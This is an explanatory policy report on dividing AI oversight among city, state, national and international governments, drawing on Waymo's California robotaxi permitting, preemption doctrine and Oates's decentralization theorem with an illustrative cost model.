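# Which Level of Government Should Oversee an AI System: City, State, Nation or International Body

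## Which governments can oversee an AI system, and how does a system cross a boundary?

Several governments usually have some authority over the same AI system: a city, a state, a nation, and sometimes a group of nations. A common proposal is to divide that authority by the system's reach, so that a city or state oversees a system that stays inside its territory and a national or international body oversees one that doesn't. Judging that proposal requires knowing what each government is allowed to do and what it means for a system to stay inside a territory.

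For example, a woman in San Francisco might cross the city one morning in a robotaxi, a self-driving passenger vehicle for hire with no human driver aboard. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the robotaxi. That evening she might ask a cloud agent, an AI system that runs on remote servers and takes actions for a user, to book her a hotel room in Berlin.

These governments have a claim over the ride:

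- San Francisco, which looks after the streets and curbs and whose fire engines have to get past the car.
- California, which writes the traffic laws and decides where Waymo may sell rides. A state commission, the CPUC, approved the company's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles in August 2026, as Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reported.
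- The US federal government, which sets safety standards for the vehicle and oversees recalls.
- Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, where Waymo's remote staff sit and whose employment and privacy laws apply to their work.

The list of governments that can oversee the hotel booking is less definite. California has a claim because the user lives there, and perhaps because the developer does business there. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* describes as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. If the servers are in Virginia, that state has a claim over at least the data center. The federal government can regulate the booking as interstate and foreign commerce. Germany and the European Union have a claim because the hotel is in Berlin, where the loss would also occur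 if the agent booked forty rooms instead of one. San Francisco has very little basis for a claim, since nothing happens on its streets.

### What each level of government may do

American cities have the weakest legal position of the three domestic levels. The US Constitution does not mention local government, and the Tenth Amendment leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the nation. A city therefore gets its powers from its state. Under Dillon's Rule, which Iowa judge John F. Dillon set out in 1868, a city has only the powers its state expressly granted, those fairly implied by the grant, and those indispensable to the city's purposes. Courts resolve reasonable doubt about a power against the city. The US Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1907, and courts have applied it to municipal powers in most states, according to the National League of Cities' *Cities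 101 Delegation of Power*.

Many states found this too rigid, partly because their legislatures met only briefly every two years and cities could do nothing new in between. From the early 1900s they adopted "home rule", a standing grant of self-government in particular fields. Home rule helps cities only as far as the state constitution or statute goes. Legislatures otherwise keep full power over the local governments they create, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Home Rule* explains. So a state can usually stop its cities from regulating robotaxis, and a city that wants a say often has to ask for it. In the San Diego region, for example, local transportation officials called for more local control after California barred Waymo from its freeways and an incident occurred at a San Diego trolley station, as Murga (2026) reported in November in *Push for local control of driverless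 vehicles continues*.

States hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, and may pass part of it to cities. A state legislature can therefore regulate an AI system without a specific clause authorizing it, as long as its law does not violate the federal Constitution or conflict with valid federal law. Congress has no such general power, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) notes, and must rely on the powers the Constitution lists, above all the power over interstate commerce. Courts have read that power broadly, so the limit seldom stops Congress from regulating a nationwide industry, and the greater obstacle is getting Congress to act at all.

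Federal agencies have even narrower authority, because each has only the powers Congress assigns to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates motor vehicle safety, while the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates interstate trucking companies and commercial drivers. NHTSA can press Waymo over a defect in its cars, but it has no authority over an AI agent that books hotels.

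The European Union's member countries have given it certain powers by treaty. In the fields where they share power with the EU, the principle of subsidiarity says that the higher level should act only where the lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest. To run driverless cars in Germany, a company needs a permit for the vehicle from a federal authority and approval of the operating area from the authority responsible in that state. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes a plan to begin with street mapping and specialist drivers at the wheel. International bodies have no police power. They have only the powers that governments grant them by treaty, and they mostly rely on those governments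 for enforcement. For example, the UN forum in Geneva writes common vehicle regulations, but countries choose whether to adopt them into their own law. The United States has stayed out of the agreement under which members accept each other's vehicle approvals.

### When two governments' rules collide

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law on the same matter. In the United States it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) classifies it by how Congress shows its intent. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating something. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest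 so dominant, that even state rules consistent with federal law are barred. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment.

Courts do not always apply preemption exactly as Congress drafted it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal scheme displaced state injury claims about car safety, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. The Court has also presumed, though inconsistently, that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers unless it made that purpose clear.

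A federal rule can be a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. New Jersey legislators have considered a bill to require driverless cars to carry cameras plus at least two other sensors, which would in effect keep out Tesla's camera-only robotaxis, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026). If Congress required cameras plus one other sensor, New Jersey could still require two others if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

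When Congress has not acted, the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine judges drew from the Commerce Clause, bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or unduly burdening it. Courts are much more forgiving of an incidental burden than of discrimination, as Open Casebook explains. Congress can lift this limit by ordinary statute, which is unusual for a constitutional limit and is the subject of *Overruling the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2005).

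### How governments divide up an ordinary car

For cars with human drivers, the division of authority is old and fairly settled. The federal government regulates vehicle design, states regulate drivers and traffic, and local governments regulate the use of streets and curbs. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, describes the federal and state roles in more detail. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply before selling them, and NHTSA investigates defects and manages recalls nationwide. States license drivers, register vehicles, enact and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. NHTSA held that these roles should stay "largely unchanged" for automated driving.

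Having states regulate drivers while the federal government regulates vehicles is difficult with driverless cars, because the split assumes that the driver and the vehicle are separate. Government Technology's *DOT Lays Out Role for States in Regulating Self Driving Cars* reported in 2016 that NHTSA had decided a car's software can be its driver for federal purposes. If so, checking whether the driver is competent (a state job) and checking whether the vehicle is well designed (a federal job) require much the same examination. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have settled the matter by barring states from regulating the "operator" of a highly automated vehicle. Amanda Essex and Ben Husch, who worked for the national association of state legislatures, objected in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Automated Driving* that this would extend federal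 control from vehicle safety to vehicle operation, which had been the states' responsibility. The bill did not become law, and as of July 2026 Congress had passed no statute on driverless vehicles.

Mark Fagan, who leads a policy project on autonomous vehicles at Harvard, would keep the old division of authority. In *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, he argued that the federal government should define and certify vehicle safety, while states should control how the vehicles operate on their streets and can experiment with different models. This is probably the most natural answer, but some failures fall under both vehicle safety and operation. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, for example, can involve federal, state and local government. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that failing to detect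 and respond to emergency scenes was a "functional insufficiency", which suggests a design fault. California treats the same event as misconduct. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, sets out the terms of SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. A company faces a fine of up to $10,000 per vehicle if its car is still blocking responders more than 30 minutes after they ask for a technician, and cities and counties can take companies that break the law to court.

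The old division also has no place for limits that companies set themselves. One such limit is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver but works only inside its domain, while a Level 5 vehicle could go anywhere at any time. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and Fagan knew of no Level 5 vehicle in service. Waymo prepares each area by repeatedly driving it in test mode, so expansion is slow and the cars stay within a mapped zone.

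A system's domain does not have to match political boundaries. Waymo's approved service area covers much of the Bay Area, which contains dozens of cities, so even a local robotaxi trip may pass through several of them. Governments can also shrink a domain, as California did when it removed freeways from Waymo's.

### Four channels of boundary crossing

An AI system crosses a boundary when its movement, supply, control or effects extend beyond one government's territory. It crosses by movement when the machine itself travels over the line, by supply when someone elsewhere builds the model or the machine, by control when the servers or remote staff are elsewhere, and by effects when the harm occurs elsewhere. The four categories were made for this report, and courts and legislatures don't use them as a test. They are useful because people who call a system "local" are generally thinking of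 only one of them. The San Francisco robotaxi, for example, is local by movement but not by supply or control.

| Channel | San Francisco robotaxi | Cloud agent booking a Berlin hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Local: stays in one metropolitan area | No machine travels |
| Supply | Crosses: one company's driving system serves many cities | Crosses: one model serves users in many places |
| Control | Crosses: remote staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Crosses: servers in another state |
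| Effects | Mostly local: crashes, blocked streets | Crosses: the hotel bears the loss in Berlin |

Waymo supplied driverless cars in 11 US cities in July 2026, with four more to come, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) put the number at 15 by mid-August. Because the cars share software, a fault can appear in any of these cities, and a fix that one city obtains may change the cars in all the others. This is one reason a city might seek help beyond its state government. San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Washington in July, after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

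When a Waymo car's software is unsure how to proceed, it can send a question to a person at a remote center. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such staff are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Half of the workforce is in the Philippines, where the median one-way connection delay is about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the American centers. Staff abroad hold a local driver's license and do not need an American one. Waymo responds to critics that these staff advise rather than drive, and that the software can reject their suggestions.

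Senator Edward Markey's staff doubted this in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report based on letters to seven companies. They cited a federal crash-safety investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The incident shows that bad remote advice can lead to a traffic violation, but how often this happens is unknown because all seven companies refused to disclose how frequently staff step in. The report also doesn't say whether that worker held an American license.

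State law has only begun to cover remote operators abroad. In February 2026 Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California's SB 1246 will require remote drivers to be in the country and hold US licenses. But the California Assembly's legislative analysis, *SB 1246*, defines a remote driver as someone who performs real-time driving tasks such as steering and braking, and treats remote assistants separately. Under that definition, Waymo's advisers in the Philippines may well fall outside the location rule. California has no right to send inspectors into an office there, though it can attach conditions to the permits Waymo needs in California.

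The robotaxi looks most like a city matter when judged by its effects. When a car stalls in a San Francisco intersection, nearly everyone affected is in the city, including the fire crew. Some effects reach further, since crash data from one city can inform regulators in another and a recall applies to every car in the fleet. The effects of the hotel booking are not concentrated in one place. The user is in California, the servers are in Virginia and any victim is in Berlin. An hour later, the same agent may be buying something for someone else from a seller in a fourth place.

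## What principle decides which level should regulate?

Several governments can lawfully regulate the robotaxi ride or the hotel booking, so the law does not settle which of them should. The usual starting point is the decentralization theorem, from the 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism* by Wallace Oates, an American economist who studied how countries divide taxing, spending and regulation among levels of government. Under the theorem, if nothing one place does affects another and a central government has no cost advantage, letting each place choose its own level of a public service works at least as well as giving every place the same level. Lipatov and Weichenrieder (2016) call this weak dominance in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*.

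The proof is short. A place that likes the uniform level can choose it and loses nothing, and a place that prefers another level can choose that and gains. The theorem does depend on four assumptions:

- The service affects only the people in the place that chooses it.
- A local government can provide it as cheaply as a central one.
- The central government provides the same level everywhere.
- Each local government knows what its residents want and tries to provide it.

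Regulation resembles a public service, since everyone in a territory lives under the same rule. Oates (2001) applied this idea to pollution standards in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*. His best example was drinking water, because contaminated tap water harms almost nobody outside the area it serves. Dinan, Cropper and Portney had studied a proposed national limit on one group of radioactive contaminants. Treatment costs far more per household in a small system than in a large one, and they estimated that households on the smallest systems would lose $650 or more a year, after counting the health benefits. Only the very largest systems would come out ahead. Costs were similarly uneven under a national arsenic limit introduced in 2000. Oates reported in *Environmental Federalism* that meeting it cost less than $1 per household a year in a district the size of New York City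 and more than $300 in very small ones. A uniform rule can therefore suit small towns badly even if their residents care as much about clean water as people elsewhere.

### A model with ten places

Suppose the residents of place i prefer a rule of strictness bᵢ. Under a rule of strictness r they lose (k/2)(r − bᵢ)², where k measures how much a mismatch hurts. Because the gap is squared, a rule twice as far from what they prefer costs them four times as much. If each place writes its own rule, r equals bᵢ and this loss is zero. A national government that has to pick a single r does best by picking the average preference, m. The total loss is then:

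Cost of uniformity = (k/2) × Σ(bᵢ − m)²

Local rules have costs too. Let S be the spillover, meaning the losses that separately chosen rules cause to outsiders and that one national rule would avoid. Let F be the cost of each rulebook beyond the first, including what companies spend to comply with it and what governments spend to run it. With n places, local rules win when:

(k/2) × Σ(bᵢ − m)² > S + (n − 1)F

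In Oates's theorem S and F are both zero, so local rules can never lose.

If ten places prefer strictness levels 1 through 10, one level each, and k = 2, the average is 5.5 and the squared gaps add up to 82.5, which is the loss from uniformity. These numbers and the ones below are invented to show the mechanism.

A robotaxi that blocks the curb mostly bothers people nearby, so for rules about where robotaxis may stop, let S = 10. Adding another city's curb rules to the car's map is fairly cheap, so let F = 3. Ten local rules then cost 10 + (9 × 3) = 37, which is less than 82.5, so local regulation is better here.

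For rules about how developers train and test a model, let the spillover S be 60, because a dangerous model can hurt people anywhere. Let F, the burden of each extra rulebook, be 20, because a developer might have to repeat expensive work for each one. Ten local rules then total 60 + (9 × 20) = 240, far more than the 82.5 for a single national rule. But F accounts for 180 of that 240. If extra rulebooks added no burden, the local total would be 60, and local rules would be better. So a large spillover does not by itself justify national rules, and the choice also depends on how high F really is.

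In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) give reasons to think that differing state rules are costly for model development. Developers spend heavily up front on research and data centers, then serve each additional customer cheaply with much the same product. For many uses of AI, such as evaluating mortgage applications, they think states are better placed to regulate. They also treat authority as a matter of degree, which fits a principle based on weighing costs, since those costs rise and fall gradually.

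There are options between ten rulebooks and one. Suppose places with similar preferences share curb rules in four groups: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 10. Mismatch adds 5 and the three extra rulebooks add 9, so even if the spillover stays at 10, the total is 24, compared with 37 for ten rulebooks and 82.5 for one. Cities could form these groups by copying each other's rules, or a state could write rules for a whole metropolitan area. Shani and Reingewertz (2025), in *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, add a regional tier to Oates's framework and find that it can deal with many spillovers between neighboring localities, which leaves less for the national government to do. This matters for a robotaxi service that covers dozens of Bay Area cities.

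Oates similarly argued that building 50 versions of a car to satisfy 50 states would be very expensive, but that two sets of emissions standards might be worth having. In the model, two rulebooks for training, one for places 1 to 5 and one for places 6 to 10, cost 40 plus the remaining spillover. They are better than a single national rule if they reduce the spillover from 60 to below 42.5.

### How the European test differs

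The EU's principle of subsidiarity sounds much like Oates's theorem. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets two conditions for subsidiarity. Member states must be unable to achieve the aim sufficiently, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and the Union must be able to achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The article also requires the Union's action to be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than the aim requires. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* describes the purpose as safeguarding the member states' ability to decide and act. Under a protocol on EUR-Lex, each national parliament has eight weeks to object to a draft law by sending a reasoned opinion that it breaches the principle.

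Oates's comparison adds up the costs of each arrangement and picks the cheaper one. Subsidiarity starts from a chosen aim and requires lawmakers to show that the lower level can't achieve it. The two can give different results. If a harm never leaves the place where it occurs (S = 0) but each rulebook costs 20, ten local rules cost 180 against 82.5 for a national one, so Oates's comparison favors centralizing. Yet each government could protect its own residents well enough, so the necessity condition fails and the power stays local, unless lawmakers also count low compliance costs as part of the aim.

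The reverse can also happen, depending on how lawmakers phrase the aim. Recital 170 of the EU's data protection regulation, reproduced in Prighter's *Adoption of Measures at Union level*, gives the objective as an equivalent level of protection throughout the Union and the free flow of personal data. Member states that write their own laws can hardly guarantee equivalence, so the subsidiarity condition is met almost by definition. Uniformity is a cost in Oates's comparison, but here it is the goal. Subsidiarity therefore limits centralization less than it first appears to, at least when lawmakers can choose uniformity as their aim. It does require the higher level to justify acting, which a comparison of costs alone doesn't.

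### A central government could write different rules for different places

The assumption that national rules must be uniform is the easiest to challenge. A national agency could, in principle, write strict curb rules for San Francisco and loose ones for Phoenix. If it knew what each city wanted and took spillovers into account, its rules would suit each city as well as local rules would and handle spillovers better.

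In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) accepted the logic but doubted that it describes real governments. A central agency has trouble finding out what people in each locality want. Even when it knows, political pressure to treat everyone equally makes it hard to give some areas more than others.

In *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (1999, published in a journal in 2003), Besley and Coate drop the assumption that a central government provides services uniformly, and find a different problem with centralization. In their model, two districts elect representatives to a legislature that can give each district a different amount of a service, paid for by a common tax. If the representative who holds power looks after only one district, that district gets too much and the other too little, and nobody knows in advance which it will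 be. Cooperation among legislators doesn't solve the problem, because voters then elect representatives who favor more spending than the voters themselves do, since the other district pays half the bill. Centralization therefore does badly when spillovers are small. As spillovers grow, each district cares more about what the other receives, so the conflict shrinks and centralization eventually becomes the better option. In their simulations, the more the districts differ, the larger the spillovers must be before that happens.

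Besley and Coate's conclusion is close to Oates's, though the reasoning differs. In Oates's framework, two identical districts should centralize if there is any spillover between them, whereas in Besley and Coate's they should still decide separately if the spillover is small.

Their model concerns spending, and AI rules don't draw on a common tax pool, so the result applies only in part. The part about power still applies, because if national rules can vary from place to place, whoever controls the legislature can vary them in their own favor. Greater spillovers also may not always strengthen the case for central control. Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, found that they can sometimes narrow the difference between centralized and decentralized systems, depending on which spends more.

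A national rule can also set only a floor and let places go above it. *Tobin Meets Oates* (2013) models people who care that everyone gets some minimum of a service. For a relevant range of such preferences, a national minimum with local top-ups did better than every other system in the analysis. Even without that concern, a floor can be better than purely local rules, as the example of the ten places shows. A floor of 4 on curb rules forces only places 1, 2 and 3 to change, at a cost of 14. That leaves seven rulebooks, and the extra ones cost 18. The total is 32 plus any remaining spillover, against 37 for purely local rules, so the floor is better if it removes more than half of the spillover of 10.

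### Competing to weaken rules, and sending costs elsewhere

Oates's theorem assumes that local governments act in their residents' interests. Critics argue that officials who want jobs and investment will weaken their rules to attract companies, and that other governments will do the same, in a "race to the bottom". If so, local rules would be too lax even where there is no spillover.

Economic models differ on whether competition between governments leads to efficient rules. In Oates and Robert Schwab's model it does, because residents value a clean environment as well as wages and vote accordingly. But they assumed that governments are too small to affect the national capital market, do not act strategically toward their neighbors, and have every tax they need. Without those assumptions, models often produce rules that are too weak.

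The evidence, most of it from American environmental policy, gives little support to the idea of a race to the bottom. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities back to the states. Oates reviewed three studies covering the period and found no sign of a race in any of them. In one, Fredriksson and Millimet found that states spent more on pollution control when their neighbors were strict but did not cut back when their neighbors were lax. Companies did respond to the rules, however. Becker and Henderson estimated that new plants in polluting industries opened at rates 26% to 45% higher in areas that met federal air standards, where controls are lighter. In a survey by Kirsten Engel, 88% of state environmental officials said that worries about industry relocating affected decisions in their state. States therefore do feel pressure to relax their standards,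 but in that period it apparently did not lead them to do so.

Governments are more tempted to compete for AI companies through rules that depend on where a company works than through rules that depend on where its users are. A robotaxi company that dislikes San Francisco's rules can't serve the city from Phoenix, so it can only delay or leave, and give up the fares. An AI developer can move its offices or choose another state for a data center without losing customers.

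Local rules can also burden outsiders. A state that hosts many developers gets their jobs and taxes while much of the harm from a bad model falls elsewhere, so it has a reason to regulate too loosely. A state with few developers can regulate too strictly, since companies and users elsewhere bear much of the cost of compliance. Fu and Phillips-Robins make this second point about national markets, where a state can't easily determine, or take account of, what its rule costs the rest of the country. Both effects count toward S, and the evidence for such spillovers is firmer than the evidence for the race. Oates described a study by List, Bulte and Shogren suggesting that states spend less, relative to the federal government, on endangered species that need large habitats. Saving those species benefits people everywhere.

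Even so, a spillover doesn't always require a national rule. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe matching grants, in which a central government pays part of a local program's cost at a rate that reflects how much outsiders benefit, while the local government still chooses. Neighboring governments can also bargain, though Oates thought this much easier when harm flows in both directions, as between states that share a bay, because each can offer to reduce the harm it does to the other. When a river carries one state's pollution into another, the upstream state has no reason to clean up unless somebody pays it. Harms from AI models probably resemble river pollution more closely, since developers cluster in a few places and their users live everywhere, which would make voluntary deals between states less promising.

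### Experiments, expertise and mistakes

When places choose different rules, others can compare the results, which a uniform rule does not allow. James Bryce praised American federalism in 1888 for allowing experiments that a large centralized country could not safely try. Oates's favorite example was emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. States tried it in the 1970s and 1980s, and he doubted that Congress would have created its national trading system for sulfur in 1990 without that experience.

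The lessons of a local experiment spill over to other places. If a city tries an unusual robotaxi rule and it fails, that city bears the harm, while every other city can learn from the result. Oates argued that local governments spend too little on research because they ignore its benefits to outsiders, and the same logic suggests they will run too few experiments. A national government can help by paying for trials and collecting comparable data, without setting the rule itself.

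The need for expertise is an argument for central regulation, and it was one reason Congress centralized drug approval and nuclear safety. Few cities can hire people able to evaluate a driving system, let alone a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. To include expertise in the calculation, suppose a local government aims for its residents' preferred strictness but typically misses by e, which adds e² to its costs, while a better-staffed national agency misses its target by only 1. For the curb rules, the national total rises from 82.5 to 92.5 and the local total rises from 37 to 37 + 10e². Local rules have the lower total until e reaches about 2.4. A city's typical error may well be smaller than that for curb stopping, but it is probably much larger for tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

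Oates replied that expertise and authority can be separated. A national agency can publish research, assess risks and offer a set of standards from which states and cities choose. This works as long as the state or city can understand the standards, which takes much less expertise than writing them.

Centralizing also means that one regulator's mistake reaches everyone. Domenic Powell's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) gives an example from banking. Before the 2008 crisis, state regulators tried to police abusive subprime lending, but the federal regulator of national banks issued a rule that stopped them from enforcing their laws against those banks. Powell, an administrative law fellow of the American Bar Association, blames the resulting gap in enforcement for letting fraud spread. The crisis had many other causes, and state enforcement might not have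 prevented it, but the case shows how a central regulator's mistake can stop officials who have noticed a problem from acting on it.

This argument is easy to overstate. In the model, a national error of 2 adds 4 units of damage in each of ten places, or 40 in total. Ten local governments that each make an independent error of 2 also add 40. The average damage is the same, but a national regulator is wrong everywhere at once, so no neighboring place can show that something better was available. That matters a lot when the worst outcome is catastrophic or hard to reverse, and little for curb rules.

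### What cheap tailoring changes

F is the number in the model that technology is most likely to change. A car company that faces two emissions standards may have to engineer two cars, while a software company can often keep one product and switch a feature on or off depending on the user's location. Suppose states want different rules on when a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and let S = 15. If the company must build and maintain a separate product for each rulebook, F might be 20, and ten local rules cost 195. If it can store the rules in a table and look up the user's state, F might be 1, and the ten rules cost 24. The break-even point is F = 7.5. Governments can also lower F by adopting model laws or by coordinating enforcement, as state bank regulators do with joint examinations.

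Tailoring of this kind requires the company to know where its users are, and its ability to do so depends on the law as well as on technology. It also requires separability, meaning that a state can regulate the service within its borders without changing it elsewhere. A disclosure label is separable, but a rule about which data may be used to train a model is not, because the developer trains the model once and everyone uses the result. F stays high for such rules no matter how good the software is. Tailoring also does not change S, since a model that follows Ohio's rules for users in Ohio can still harm people in Indiana.

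Low tailoring costs help a national regulator too. If a robotaxi can follow ten cities' curb rules at little cost, it can do so whether ten city councils or one federal agency wrote them. So a low F weakens the case for a single uniform rule, but it doesn't by itself show that cities should write the separate rules. That depends on who knows more about the local streets, and on whether a national legislature would let San Francisco's rules differ from Phoenix's.

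## Who has governed robotaxis?

In most US states, cities have had very little authority over robotaxis. Either a state agency issues the permits, or state law lets companies operate on a few general conditions, and many legislatures have barred cities from adding their own rules. Many people assume that cities govern robotaxis, since the cars work inside one metropolitan area and their most visible failures happen on city streets. Weighing local preferences against spillovers would also give cities a good share of the authority, at least over curbs.

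NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transportation departments, describes three common situations. In Texas and Florida, state law forbids cities to regulate any part of robotaxi testing or service. In California, state permits replace local ones. Washington and Illinois were still working out their rules in early 2026 and seemed likely to leave cities some authority. Even in Texas or Florida, cities may be able to apply general laws, such as zoning rules for the depots where the cars charge overnight. But according to NACTO, city staff rarely have data on how robotaxis affect traffic or safety, so they can struggle even to document a problem.

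### California's two state regulators

California divides the work between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The legislature authorized testing in 2012, and the DMV first allowed cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018. The DMV tightened its rules in April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. A new robotaxi company now has to go through these steps:

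1. It tests with a safety driver for at least 50,000 miles, under a DMV permit.
2. It tests without a driver for another 50,000 miles, under a second permit.
3. It applies to the DMV for a deployment permit and submits a safety case, which is a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.
4. It applies to the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides, with a plan for keeping passengers safe. The commissioners vote on this first application.
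5. When it wants to serve a larger area, it goes back to the DMV, and then to the CPUC, whose staff can approve the expansion without a vote.

In August 2026, a letter from California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) staff, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), approved a larger service area for Waymo and a new vehicle called the Ojai. Sinkewicz reported that the expansion added Sacramento and San Diego to a service area that already covered the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

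No step requires a city's consent. A city can file a protest, but the DMV must approve an application once the company has shown that its vehicles are safe and that it meets the rules. Cities lack a role partly because California treats robotaxi companies as charter carriers, which the CPUC licenses along with ride-hailing companies such as Uber. Cities license taxis, so a taxi and a robotaxi that pick up passengers on the same corner answer to different governments, which Government Technology called a legal quirk. San Francisco does control access to the airport it owns, and Waymo needed an airport permit in 2025 before it could operate there.

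### San Francisco's lawsuit

In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's application to sell rides throughout the city. It described 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes or hours. It thought the reported cases were a fraction of the total, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

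The CPUC approved Waymo on August 10, 2023, along with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. San Francisco complained that the approvals put no limit on the service area, hours or number of cars (San Francisco City Attorney, *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion*, 2023). The city asked for a pause and then for a new vote, which the commission refused in November. The city sued the commission on December 11 (Washington Examiner, *San Francisco sues California commission for allowing self-driving vehicle expansion*).

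By then the DMV had done part of what the city wanted. In October 2023 it shut down Cruise's driverless cars because they posed an "unreasonable risk to the public". People blamed those cars for most of the city's robotaxi problems after the vote. San Francisco had been right to worry about one of the two companies, but only a state agency could act on that concern.

The city lost its lawsuit on January 14, 2025, when a state appeals court ruled that Waymo's permit was valid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). The court would overturn the commission only if no reasonable person could have reached its conclusions. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* summarizes the reasoning. The city mainly argued that the commission had considered the safety of passengers and ignored everyone else on the street. The court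 replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and knew far more about it, so the commission could reasonably rely on the DMV. It also found that the incidents in the record were few and fairly minor.

The ruling settled who had authority, but neither the CPUC, which focused on passengers, nor the DMV, which focused on driving, systematically tracked the harm San Francisco complained about most, which was robotaxis blocking streets. Before 2026 the DMV did not require companies with deployment permits to report these blockages, and legislative staff noted in 2024 that the ones San Francisco had reported were known only from 911 calls and social media posts. The DMV at that time could also only suspend or revoke a permit, which is a drastic response to a car that blocks a lane for twenty minutes. The CPUC adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024, and the DMV's 2026 rules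 require companies to report immobilized vehicles.

Los Angeles had no more success in stopping Waymo's growth. When commission staff approved an expansion into parts of Los Angeles and San Mateo counties in March 2024, the city's transportation department asked the commissioners to review the decision, according to a later CPUC document. Waymo has since expanded its Los Angeles service.

### From city rules to city enforcement

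In 2024 Dave Cortese, a state senator from San Jose, tried to give cities some of this authority. His bill, SB 915, would have let cities of at least 250,000 people cap the number of robotaxis, limit their hours, set maximum fares and write their own schedule of fines. Cities could not have banned the cars. A smaller city could have adopted an ordinance only if it bordered a city that already had one and the two ordinances were substantially consistent. This would have limited the number of different rulebooks in a metropolitan area.

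The state Senate passed the bill 26–9, but staff in the other chamber found most of it unnecessary. Their analysis, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024), made these objections:

- Fare limits protect people who hail a cab without knowing the price, whereas an app shows the price before the ride.
- A citywide cap restricts cars even at times and in places with no congestion, so a congestion charge would be better targeted.
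- The state already requires vehicle inspections and $5 million of insurance.
- Cities might write tickets to raise money, since more than 730 American municipalities get at least a tenth of their revenue from fines and fees.

The point about fares is convincing, but the point about caps is a weaker argument against local control, because a city could levy a congestion charge just as a state could. Limiting the fines could have addressed the worry about them.

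The same analysis gives a rough estimate of what the extra local rules would cost the state. The CPUC expected to need about $276,000 a year for another legal position as more cities wrote ordinances, and the DMV expected costs of over $100,000. These are small amounts for state agencies. The rules would probably have cost companies more, and critics warned that differing local rules would make it hard for robotaxis to cross city lines. Cortese withdrew the bill when the committee proposed amendments that he thought would severely weaken local control.

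He returned in 2026 with SB 1246, which sets statewide duties and lets cities help enforce them. An early version would have required one remote worker for every five robotaxis. Waymo, which has about 70 on duty, would have needed 600 with its whole fleet running. Staff at the California Assembly cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that a person supervises five to seven automated vehicles best and starts to micromanage with as few as three. But the staff doubted that parts of the bill were lawful. For example, the bill required the state highway patrol to approve each vehicle's manual override system, but the federal government normally regulates vehicle design.

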